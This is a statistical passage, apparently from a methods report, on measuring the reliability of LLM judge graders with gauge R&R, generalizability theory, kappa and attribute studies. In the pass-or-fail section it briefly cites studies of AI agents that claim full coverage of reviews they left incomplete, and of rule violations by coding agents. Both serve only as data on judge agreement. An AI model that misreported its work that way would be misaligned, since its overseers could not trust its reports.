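The grader has gone from unacceptable to possibly acceptable, and up a class in Wheeler's system, without any change in how it scores. If two answers deserve scores one point apart, it still puts them in the wrong order about 16% of the time. In a real study, the figures might improve even more, because a grader may be more consistent on extreme answers, which would also lower the average error.

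R falls when a system improves and its answers become more alike. Halving the standard deviation of their true scores would move a grader with an R of 0.80 from the first class to the bottom of the second.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows this dependence in a simulation where a judge model marked 210 responses against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. The reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the responses varied in quality. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% had nearly the same coefficient (0.451 and 0.457) when the less accurate judge marked more varied responses. This coefficient measures how consistently the checklist items rank the responses, so the conversion to %GRR doesn't apply to it, but it depends on the spread of the cases in the same way.

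Factory engineers face the same problem. Kenneth Bassett, a reader replying to Wheeler (2013) in *Gauge R&R Methods Compared*, found that the choice of ten parts greatly affects both %GRR and ndc. He had been including parts from outside the tolerance on both sides to check that the gauge could tell good parts from bad. That is a sensible test, but the resulting %GRR doesn't describe how the gauge performs on ordinary production. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that the part variance describes the sampled parts, not the gauge.

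Even a representative sample of ten cases gives only a rough %GRR. Wheeler calls the estimate of part variation from so few parts "soft". If a ten-case study reports a %GRR of 26%, the grader's error is known exactly, and the true scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for the actual %GRR is still about 15% to 37%, which spans the 30% limit.

When the parts in a study don't represent production, Down and colleagues recommend ignoring the study's total variation and using the tolerance or a separate estimate of process variation instead. A separate estimate is easy to get for LLM graders, because developers often have thousands of past scores. They can take the standard deviation of the errors from the gauge study and the spread of cases from the past scores. If those scores all came from one grader, they don't include differences in severity between graders, so the analyst has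 to add that variance to the total.

### Limits for LLM judges

Researchers usually judge LLM graders by looser standards from psychology and content analysis. *The Coin Flip Judge?* follows a convention that calls an intraclass correlation below 0.60 "poor to moderate". *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which uses judge models to assess AI agents, describes agreement between runs as strong when nearly all its measures have a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a threshold of 0.8. If these statistics were reliability coefficients in the sense used above, the three thresholds would correspond to %GRRs of about 63%, 55% and 45%. All three studies applied their thresholds to repeated runs, so a grader can pass without being tested with a different judge model or wording. Zhu and Zhang used stricter thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99, which their graders failed, but chose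 them for particular experiments.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits for LLM judges. Item response theory, another method from educational testing, estimates a hidden quality for each case from the scores it receives. Choi and colleagues had each judge model score the cases with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They treat a more thorough rewrite as a new instrument that needs its own test. Their statistical model assumes that a case has the same quality under all four versions, but lets each version turn quality into scores differently.

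A judge model must meet two conditions:

- **Prompt consistency.** For each version of the prompt, Choi and colleagues group the cases by score and measure how much estimated quality varies within the groups. The standard deviation of the four results, divided by their mean, must be no more than 0.10.
- **Marginal reliability.** The variance of the estimated qualities, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates, must be at least 0.7.

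The limit of 0.10 differs from the manual's 10%, despite the matching number, because it doesn't compare error with the differences among cases. Choi and colleagues justify it with a theorem that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, which here means within 20% of the mean. But with a limit of 0.15, the same theorem would guarantee that they lie within 30% of the mean, so it doesn't favour any particular limit. They also cite the use of 0.10 in analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology, but chemists apply it to repeated measurements, not to four estimates of the variance within score groups. The 0.7 is a convention from psychology.

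Choi and colleagues tested seven judge models, now dated, on twenty combinations of benchmark and quality. No model met both conditions on all twenty, and GPT-4o met both on six. When judging images, every model passed on reliability (0.80 to 0.96) and failed on prompt consistency (0.16 to 1.32). Judge models can therefore rank images reliably even though small edits to the prompt change how their scores relate to quality.

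Choi and colleagues interpret a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* criticises this interpretation, and one of Choi and colleagues' own experiments also counts against it. GPT-4o's reliability for the naturalness of dialogue was 0.57 on a 3-point scale, which fails, but 0.95 on a 5-point scale. GPT-4o had the ability in both cases, but the 3-point scale recorded too little of what it could distinguish.

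Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole grader, a developer can accept only its safer verdicts. The risk score of Ba and colleagues ranks the verdicts of a panel of judge models by how uncertain the panel is, how well each model fits the pattern of the others, and how much the verdict depends on changes such as swapping the order of the answers. On chatbot conversations, the panel's majority was wrong in 34% of all cases but in only 20% of the half with the lowest risk. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the error rate fell from 23% to 6%. Because the score only ranks verdicts relative to each other, the error rate in the lowest-risk half may still be too high, and a developer needs correct answers for a sample of those cases to find out.

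### What a %GRR can support

A low %GRR is good evidence that a grader can distinguish answers, if the study used representative cases and varied the judge model and wording as they will vary in practice. %GRR also helps in choosing between graders tested on the same cases, because the choice of cases can't then favour one study over another. But a low %GRR doesn't show that a grader can distinguish systems. Anand points out that a study of individual items assesses the quality of the labels, not the validity of a benchmark.

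A low %GRR also doesn't show that the scores are correct. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated judge models. This consistent error adds to the variance among cases, so it counts as signal and lowers the %GRR. A grader with a high %GRR can still be usable when someone needs only an average over many answers, because errors that are independent from one answer to the next largely cancel.

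The standard deviation of the errors, in points, is often more useful than a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. For the simulated grader it is 0.72, so a single score of 4.0 has a 95% margin of about 1.4 points either way. If the pass mark is 3, one such score isn't enough to show that an answer deserves to pass.

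## How many judge models, wordings, runs and cases to use

A single score from Kishore's simulated grader has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 points, and averaging several scores would narrow it. An analyst can use the variances from a gauge study to calculate by how much, and whether extra calls should go to more runs, more wordings or more judge models. In generalizability theory, this step is called a decision study, or D-study. It takes only arithmetic, so an analyst can compare many designs before running any of them.

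### Dividing each variance

Averaging reduces an error only if the error differs among the scores being averaged. Three judge models have separate severities that partly cancel, so the variance of their average severity is a third of the variance for one model. Five runs of one judge model share the same severity, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. The analyst therefore divides the variance of each error by the number of separate draws of that error in the design.

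Let w be the number of wordings, j the number of judge models, r the number of runs of each combination, and V a variance. If the scores only have to rank the cases, the formula that Kishore gives is:

relative error = V(case × wording) ÷ w + V(case × judge) ÷ j + V(case × wording × judge) ÷ wj + V(run) ÷ wjr

If someone compares the scores with a pass mark, severity counts too:

absolute error = relative error + V(wording) ÷ w + V(judge) ÷ j + V(wording × judge) ÷ wj

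In both cases, reliability is V(case) divided by the sum of V(case) and the error. For two wordings, two judge models and one run, the simulated variances give a relative error of

0.052 ÷ 2 + 0.154 ÷ 2 + 0.072 ÷ 4 + 0.108 ÷ 4 = 0.148

and a reliability of 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.148) = .88. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Wordings | Judge models | Runs | Calls per case | Relative error | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for score levels |
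|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.386 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.300 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.212 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.163 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.148 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.079 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.072 | .94 | .91 |

Averaging five runs removes four-fifths of the run variance but leaves the other variance terms unchanged. Adding runs alone can't raise reliability above .80, a level that one call to each of three judge models already exceeds. Doubling the number of judge models halves the run term, as doubling the runs would, and also halves two other terms. In the last row, 48 more calls per case raise reliability by only .01. With the twelve-call design, the margin on a case's score is about 0.7 points instead of 1.4.

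The ranking of these designs depends on the variances Kishore chose. Repeated runs would do better if a grader's scores varied a lot from run to run and the judge models mostly agreed.

Dividing by the number of judge models also assumes that their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth about 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. A D-study doesn't reveal this, because a mistake that every judge model makes about a case looks like a real feature of the case.

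### The ceiling with one judge model

When the aim is to compare systems, the design has a number of questions, q, and each new question adds one case per system. With a single wording, the error becomes:

relative error = V(system × question) ÷ q + V(system × judge) ÷ j + V(system × question × judge) ÷ qj + V(run) ÷ qjr

With one judge model, j is 1. As the number of questions grows, every term shrinks towards zero except V(system × judge), which isn't divided by q. Reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

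ceiling = V(system) ÷ (V(system) + V(system × judge))

If a judge model gives higher scores to one system's style, it will do so on question after question. Using more questions lets you measure this bias more precisely but doesn't remove it.

In September 2026, Anand estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, the variance among systems was 0.044 and the system-by-judge variance was about 0.029, so the ceiling was 0.044 ÷ 0.073, or 0.60. The table compares all nine of Anand's judge models with the six current ones and gives the number of judge models needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions and three runs.

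| Questions | Ceiling, nine judge models | Needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, six current models | Needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

Anand built the screened set by keeping the questions on which five systems' scores differed most. This raised the variance among systems to about ten times the MT-Bench figure but also raised the interactions, because questions that separate systems sharply also rank them in different orders.

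A ceiling depends on the benchmark, the judge models and the systems being compared. The nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench falls from 0.600 to 0.404 when the systems are Anand's 14 models instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt configuration. The estimates are also imprecise. Anand concludes that one current judge model can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of questions, but the estimated ceiling of 0.798 has a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above 0.8.

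The figure of 25 judge models comes mostly from using only 30 questions. A reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench allows an error variance of 0.011, and with 30 questions the system-by-question term alone is 0.0095. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, that term falls to 0.0036, and by the same formula about five judge models would be enough. Anand advises adding judge models before adding questions once a study has a modest number of questions, but 30 is too few for that advice to apply here.

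Anand also tested the division rule on real scores by averaging random groups of two or three judge models and measuring how much the groups disagreed about systems. The variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value. The rule only applies to distinct models. Using the same model through a second provider added at most 5% of the disagreement found between different models, so counting it as another judge would gain almost nothing.

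Other experiments also found errors that more data didn't remove. In *CyclicJudge*, a randomly chosen judge model and the full panel of five ranked different systems first on MT-Bench about half the time, whether the single judge made 5 or 50 calls per question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested ordinary 95% intervals calculated from chatbot comparisons with one judge model and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judge models and wordings. With 100 comparisons, more of the intervals contained it because they were wider.

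Extra data stops helping sooner with some judge models than with others. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judge models' verdicts with people's votes. For the judge models that agreed best with voters, 25 verdicts were enough to settle almost every pair of systems that people clearly told apart. For the others, a quarter or more of the pairs remained unsettled at every sample size tested.

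None of this limits a claim about one named judge model, which enough questions can establish as firmly as anyone likes.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

A developer usually wants to know whether a particular gap between two systems is real. The minimum detectable difference (MDD) gives the answer in points:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error)

The formula includes a 2 because both systems' averages contain error, and 1.96 gives the usual 5% rate of false alarms when the systems are equal. On MT-Bench, with one judge model and one run, Anand's MDD is 0.63 points on a 5-point scale for 30 questions and 0.54 for 80. With unlimited questions, it would still be about 0.47. A true difference equal to the MDD would reach significance only half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a true difference must be about 1.4 times the MDD, or 0.90 points with 30 questions.

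Anand prefers the MDD to a reliability coefficient because it doesn't include the variance among systems, which is hard to estimate from 42 systems. The interval around the MDD was about ±7%, while the interval for the variance among systems was wider than the estimate.

Most published work ignores the variance due to the judge. Resampling only the questions gives margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points on Anand's four question sets, whereas the minimum detectable differences (MDDs) with 30 questions are 0.58 to 1.24 points.

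Anand then collected improvements that papers had reported on LLM-scored benchmarks. Across 60 of them, converted to a 5-point scale, the median was 0.28 points. Seventeen were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17, and all were below the MDD of 0.54.

That comparison is probably too harsh. The 0.54 comes from the nine-judge panel, which includes the three models Anand added as tests. If the other variances stayed the same, using only the six current models would lower the MDD to about 0.39, still more than twice the median improvement. The 0.54 is also based on systems from different companies and years, whereas a paper often compares two versions of one model. A judge model's biases probably affect both versions similarly, so they partly cancel. The seventeen improvements may be real, but results from a single judge model on MT-Bench are weak evidence that another judge model would confirm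 them.

### Changing the scoring instructions

Anand scored every question set with one general rubric from 0 to 5. MT-Bench has its own prompt template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. When Anand switched to these and compared the two protocols on the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judge models, the results improved:

| | General rubric | MT-Bench's own protocol |
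|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Ceiling with one judge model | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judge models needed for 0.8 with 30 questions | 18 | 3 |
| MDD with 30 questions, on a 5-point scale | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The ceiling of 0.798 matches the figure for the six current judge models by coincidence. The MDD fell by much less than the ceiling rose, so the new protocol helped mainly by spreading the systems' scores further apart. Anand changed the template, scale and reference answers together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Anand says the change adds no cost per call, but it makes the prompts longer.

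One judge model needs many more questions as the target reliability approaches the ceiling. Under MT-Bench's own protocol, two judge models with 30 questions reach a reliability of 0.75, and one judge model needs 77 questions to match them. Reaching 0.78 takes three judge models with 30 questions or one with 209. For 0.80, no number of questions is enough for one judge model. Before Anand matched the two sets of data, the estimated ceiling was 0.804, and one judge model needed 860 questions to reach 0.80. Such large figures mean little, because a tiny change in the ceiling can make them infinite.

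### Asking which answer is better

Many benchmarks ask the judge model to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, and judge models that disagree about scores can still agree about which answer is better. Anand had four judge models compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions, with the answers in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986. Only 11 systems had complete data, so the 95% interval runs from 0.934 to 1, but even its lower end is above every ceiling Anand found for scores.

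However, the order of the answers affects direct comparisons. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and this advantage reached 25 points for one system. The median improvement in 53 published win rates was 7.0 points, so an evaluation that always shows the new system first could produce a typical improvement from position alone. Running both orders and averaging the results removes most of the effect but doubles the number of calls. Direct comparison also seems more sensitive to irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding irrelevant features that judge models favour reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of judgements based on separate scores.

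Anand concludes from the ceiling that one judge model is enough for pairwise comparison. That holds for systems as different as these, whose win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, but not for systems with smaller gaps. With one judge model judging each pair in both orders, the MDD is 19.1 percentage points for 30 questions and 10.1 for 500. At 500 questions the judge model is the main constraint, because the published system-by-judge variance, 0.0011, implies an MDD of about 9.2 points even with unlimited questions. Anand instead attributes the 10.1 points to the noise in a few hundred win-or-lose results. Adding a second judge model at 500 questions lowers the MDD to 7.5 points, which no number of extra questions could do with one judge model.

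### Rotating the judge models

Having several judge models score every answer multiplies the cost. *CyclicJudge* avoids this by assigning each answer to one judge model in rotation. It shuffles the questions, sends the first answer to model A, the second to model B and so on, then returns to A after the last model. Each answer gets one score, as it would with a single judge model, but every judge model scores an equal share of a system's answers, so strict and lenient models balance out in the system's average.

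The paper compares rotation with two alternatives for a panel of K judge models, n questions and a budget of B calls per question. In the formulas, "answers" is the variance among a system's repeated answers to one question, and "judge" is the variance of the judge models' average leniency towards that system. The last column shows values before division by nB, using the variances for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench with five judge models.

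| Method | Variance of the system's average | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge model scores each answer | (K × answers + residual) ÷ nB | 2.32 |
| A random judge model scores each answer | (answers + judge + residual) ÷ nB | 1.87 |
| Judge models rotate | (answers + residual) ÷ nB | 1.37 |

The first method scores each answer five times, so the same number of judge calls covers only a fifth as many answers. The second covers more answers, but chance may give one system more of the lenient judge models. Rotation avoids both problems. Across the five systems tested, it cut this variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment.

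Rotation also made rankings steadier. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, the top system differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single judge model, 33% with random assignment, 27% when all five models scored each answer, and 20% with rotation. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, all three methods that used the whole panel always found the same winner as the full data, so rotation had no advantage there.

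Rotation cancels only each judge model's average leniency towards a system. A judge model's harshness on certain questions remains as noise. Each answer's score also includes the full error of the one model that graded it, so rotation suits comparisons of systems but not decisions about individual answers. When comparing systems, it is best to have the same judge model grade every system's answer to a given question, so that any harshness on that question affects all the systems equally.

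### Spending a fixed number of calls

Suppose a developer can afford 120 calls per system and wants the result to hold for other judge models. Anand's variances for MT-Bench give these MDDs:

| Questions | Judge models | Runs | MDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 4, all scoring every answer | 1 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 4, in rotation | 1 | 0.31 |

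The fourth row is the best split Anand found among designs in which every judge model scores every answer. The best split was 60 questions and six judge models for 360 calls, and 108 questions and ten judge models for 1,080. One run was best at every budget. Rotation does better with the same number of calls, but it needs more questions, and every system has to answer each of them. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the developer would have to write more of the same kind to use the rows with 120.

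For another benchmark or grader, the variances will differ, and the developer has to find the best split again:

1. Decide what the scores have to tell apart, whether the claim should hold for other judge models, and what difference would matter in practice.
2. Settle the rubric, the scale and any reference answers. Changing them later changes the variances.
3. Spend part of the budget on a small crossed pilot with two runs of each combination. A rotated design can't replace it, because it can't separate the interactions from the noise.
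4. Put the pilot's variances into the formula for each design that the remaining calls would cover, starting with one run, and choose the design with the smallest error. Then repeat the calculation with the judge variances at the top of their intervals, since a pilot with three judge models estimates them poorly.
5. If even the best design can't detect the difference that matters, limit the claim to the judge models in the study or look for a better protocol.

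The last step will sometimes rule out a comparison. Neighbouring systems in Anand's top ten were 0.010 to 0.013 points apart. One judge model would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three would do little better.

*Hidden Measurement Error* tested a similar procedure on multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of the judge model. Based on a pilot with 30 questions, the projected best design added questions first, then prompt wordings once the questions ran out. With large budgets, this design had half the error of asking every question once under one wording. At every budget, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the projected best design.

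Extra runs are worthwhile when the judge model and wording are fixed and each answer needs a dependable score, for example because many scores fall close to the pass mark. Run variance is then the only error that more calls can reduce. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) reduces the number of calls needed by assigning more runs to the cases whose scores vary most. On 1,000 chatbot answers, this method needed about 50,000 calls to reach roughly the accuracy that equal numbers of runs per answer reached with 100,000, measured by the largest gap between an estimated score and the judge model's own long-run average. But it used the first 20,000 calls, about 20 per answer, to learn which cases were noisy, so it offers little to a developer who can make only three or four runs per answer.

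It would also be best to spend the whole budget on runs of a single judge model if judge models differed only in noise and price. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* that if every judge model's scores for a case average out to the correct score, all the money for that case should go to the model with the lowest product of price and variance. They suggest that this assumption may be roughly true after calibration. But correcting for severity doesn't remove a judge model's preferences for particular answers and systems, which are the reason to pay for a second judge model.

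## Pass-or-fail grades

Splitting variance among cases, judge models, wordings and runs works well for scores on a scale, but many safety graders return only "safe" or "unsafe". Down and colleagues give a separate procedure for instruments that sort parts into categories, because their calculations for numerical readings don't apply to such instruments. *Measurement system analysis for categorical data* (2007) also rules out the standard method when the categories have no natural order.

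### Why the noise differs from case to case

If an analyst records each flag as 1 and each pass as 0, a grader that flags a case with probability p has an average verdict of p on that case. A flag differs from that average by 1 − p and a pass by p, so the variance among runs is p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

| Chance of a flag | Run variance | Chance that two runs disagree |
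|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 18% |

The standard model gives every case the same run variance. With pass-or-fail verdicts, that figure is too high for clear cases and too low for borderline ones, and it depends on how many borderline cases the study includes.

In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to each of 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. On average, two runs on the same prompt disagreed 6.4% of the time. All of the disagreement came from ten prompts, where the rate was 32.2%, and the verdict was the same in every run on the other 40.

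Some distinctions also produce more disagreement than others. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 examined 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete. It judged each case eight times, deciding whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of the cases. In 43 of the other 69, the verdicts differed over whether the agent had failed to mention the gap or had claimed full coverage.

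### The manual's attribute study

An attribute study compares repeated verdicts with the known status of each part. In the manual's example, a go/no-go gauge should accept parts between 0.45 and 0.55 and reject the rest. Three appraisers each judge 50 parts three times. The team aims for about a quarter of the parts to be near the lower limit and another quarter near the upper limit, where mistakes are most likely. It also measures the parts with a more precise instrument and finds that 16 are bad.

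Appraiser A gave the same verdict three times on 42 parts, B on 45 and C on 40. All nine verdicts matched on 39 parts. In the table, effectiveness is the share of parts on which all three of an appraiser's verdicts were correct. A miss is a verdict that accepts a bad part, and a false alarm is one that rejects a good part.

| | Effectiveness | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraiser A | 84% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
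| Appraiser B | 90% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Appraiser C | 80% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| *Limit: acceptable* | at least 90% | at most 2% | at most 5% |
| *Limit: marginal* | at least 80% | at most 5% | at most 10% |
| *Limit: unacceptable* | under 80% | over 5% | over 10% |

All three appraisers have unacceptable miss rates, although B meets the acceptable level on the other two measures. Effectiveness is a demanding measure, because a part counts only if all three verdicts on it are right. A was right in 142 of 150 verdicts, or 95%, but has an effectiveness of only 84%. More runs per part would lower effectiveness further.

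Down and colleagues describe these limits as rules of thumb that reflect individual beliefs about acceptable risk. They would instead base the decision on the consequences for the customer.

With an LLM grader, each combination of judge model and wording replaces an appraiser, and expert labels usually provide the reference. Misses and false alarms need separate figures because an overall error rate can hide a large difference between them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether short science answers made certain points, and 95% of its verdicts were right. It rejected 0.1% of the points that were present (false alarms) but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent (misses). By the manual's limits, the false-alarm rate is acceptable but the miss rate is not, even at the bottom of its 95% interval of 5.5% to 15.5%.

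### Cohen's kappa when failures are rare

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two sets of verdicts match. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two graders would reach if each flagged its usual share of cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. As a rule of thumb, Down and colleagues regard values above 0.75 as good to excellent and values below 0.40 as poor. Their appraisers had kappas of 0.78 to 0.86 with one another and 0.77 to 0.92 with the reference.

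Suppose a grader judges 1,000 cases twice:

| | Run 2 flags | Run 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Run 1 passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The runs agree on 980 cases, or 98%. Each flags 2% of the cases, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

The 98% measures how often a rerun would leave a verdict unchanged, but most of those verdicts are easy passes. Someone who acts on the flags needs to know that only 10 of the 20 cases flagged in one run are flagged again in the other. When flags are rare, kappa is close to this repeat rate, here 50%. The kappa estimate is rough despite the 1,000 cases, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.68, because only 30 cases were flagged in either run.

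Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa to measure agreement when most results fall into one category. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), failures by OpenAI and Anthropic models fell into the same category 95.1% of the time. But one category contained about 96% of the failures, so 93.0% agreement was expected by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.29. The paper calls kappa the more honest figure. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because it can drop sharply on such lopsided data, and reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

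PABAK and AC1 don't solve the problem when the rare verdicts are the important ones. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information to raw agreement. In the example, PABAK is 0.96 and AC1 is 0.98. If each run had flagged ten different cases, with no overlap between runs, raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 would barely change, but kappa would fall to −0.01.

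*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation by coding agents, compared with 0.85 on a more common task. The rarity of the violations, which the paper gives as the reason, only partly explains the low values. A negative kappa means that the two sets of flags overlapped less than chance would predict, and with so few violations, they probably didn't overlap at all. The results therefore provide no evidence that Gemini can find these violations, though they are only weak evidence that it is a poor judge.

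Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Appraiser B catches 93.8% of bad parts and wrongly rejects 2.0% of good ones, which gives a kappa of 0.92 with the reference when 32% of the parts are bad. If only 0.27% were bad, the same error rates would give a kappa of 0.20, and Down and colleagues calculate that only 11% of the parts B rejected would actually be bad. A kappa from a study with many added failures is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use.

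Chance agreement can also be high when failures are not rare. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judge models and found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The clearest report gives all four counts from the table, so readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

### The performance curve

A gauge performance curve shows the chance that a part passes at each true value. For a perfect gauge, the chance jumps from 0 to 100% at the limit. Measurement error turns the jump into a slope, and bias moves the slope sideways. In the manual's example, the permitted torque is 0.6 to 1.0 newton metres, and the gauge reads 0.05 too high on average with a standard deviation of 0.05. A part at 0.5 should always fail, but its readings average 0.55, one standard deviation below the lower limit, so it passes 16% of the time.

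A grader with a cut score has the same kind of curve. Suppose the pass mark is 7 out of 10, and the grader scores half a point too high on average with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the curve is:

| Correct score | Chance of a pass | |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3% | █ |
| 5.5 | 11% | ██ |
| 6.0 | 27% | █████ |
| 6.5 | 50% | ██████████ |
| 7.0 | 73% | ███████████████ |
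| 7.5 | 89% | ██████████████████ |
| 8.0 | 97% | ███████████████████ |

An analyst can also estimate the grader's bias and noise from its verdicts. Half the runs pass at 6.5, so the bias is 7 − 6.5 = 0.5 points. The pass rate rises from 16% at 5.7 to 84% at 7.3. That range spans two standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.8.

Minitab's *Data requirements for the AIAG method for an attribute gage study* lists the requirements for the manual's version of this calculation. The study must have at least eight parts with known, roughly evenly spaced values, and the gauge must check each part 20 times. The part at one end must never pass, the part at the other end must always pass, and each part in between must pass on some checks and fail on others. In the manual's example, only two of the first eight parts gave mixed results, so the team had to find four more near the limit.

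An answer's true level of harm is harder to establish than a rod's length, because experts would have to agree on it using a finer scale than safe or unsafe. Answers at the same level can also differ in other ways that affect the grader. *Discussion of "The Statistical Evaluation of Categorical Measurements"* (Danila, MacKay and Steiner, 2014) gives the example of a scratched product, whose chance of passing depends on its colour and the lighting as well as the size of the scratch. A study of a grader therefore needs several different answers at each level.

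The item response model of Choi and colleagues doesn't need expert levels because it estimates each case's level from the verdicts. With two possible verdicts, the model is an S-shaped curve with one parameter for the threshold and one for the steepness. But if the grader is too lenient everywhere, the estimated levels shift too, so the curve can't reveal bias.

If the grader produces a score before applying the pass mark, it is best to keep the score, because the analyst can then estimate the error from an ordinary gauge study and calculate the curve. Generalizability theory also has an index for pass marks, Φ(λ), but it measures squared distances from the pass mark, not the chance of a correct verdict. When *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* applied it to verdicts with no errors, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68.

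### Three ways to analyse the verdicts

The simplest option is to fit the usual linear model to the zeros and ones. In the example with 1,000 cases, the variance among cases is 0.0096 and the average run variance is 0.0100. This gives a reliability of 0.49, the same as kappa. The variances still add up, so the study-planning formulas work for averages over many cases. But the model can predict a negative probability of a flag, and because it uses one run variance for all cases, it gives the wrong margin of error for individual cases.

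*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* fits a linear model to its safety verdicts. Run variance ranged from 0.001 for answers giving specialized advice to 0.033 for those about sex crimes. As a check, the paper also fits a logistic model to its multiple-choice data. Differences among questions remained the largest source of variance, but the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. The choice between a linear and a logistic model probably matters more for the safety data, where 94% of verdicts were "safe".

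A logistic mixed model adds up terms for the case, wording, judge model and their interactions to get the log-odds of a flag, which is the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of a pass. It converts the log-odds to a probability p and treats each verdict as a random draw with that probability, so the run variance is p(1 − p). A judge model that is stricter by 1 unit of log-odds raises the chance of a flag from 50% to 73% for a borderline case, but only from 1% to 2.7% for a clear pass. The `glmer` function in the lme4 package fits this model with `family = binomial`.

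In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The guide distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, a logistic mixed model estimated accuracy on all similar questions more precisely than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions.

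The statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation within them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, describes two tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models scored about 83%. Answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task, although its questions differed more in difficulty. These experiments tested systems that answer questions, so a study of graders has to add terms for judge models and wordings. The UK's AI Security Institute proposes a related Bayesian approach that evaluates the systems and their graders together.

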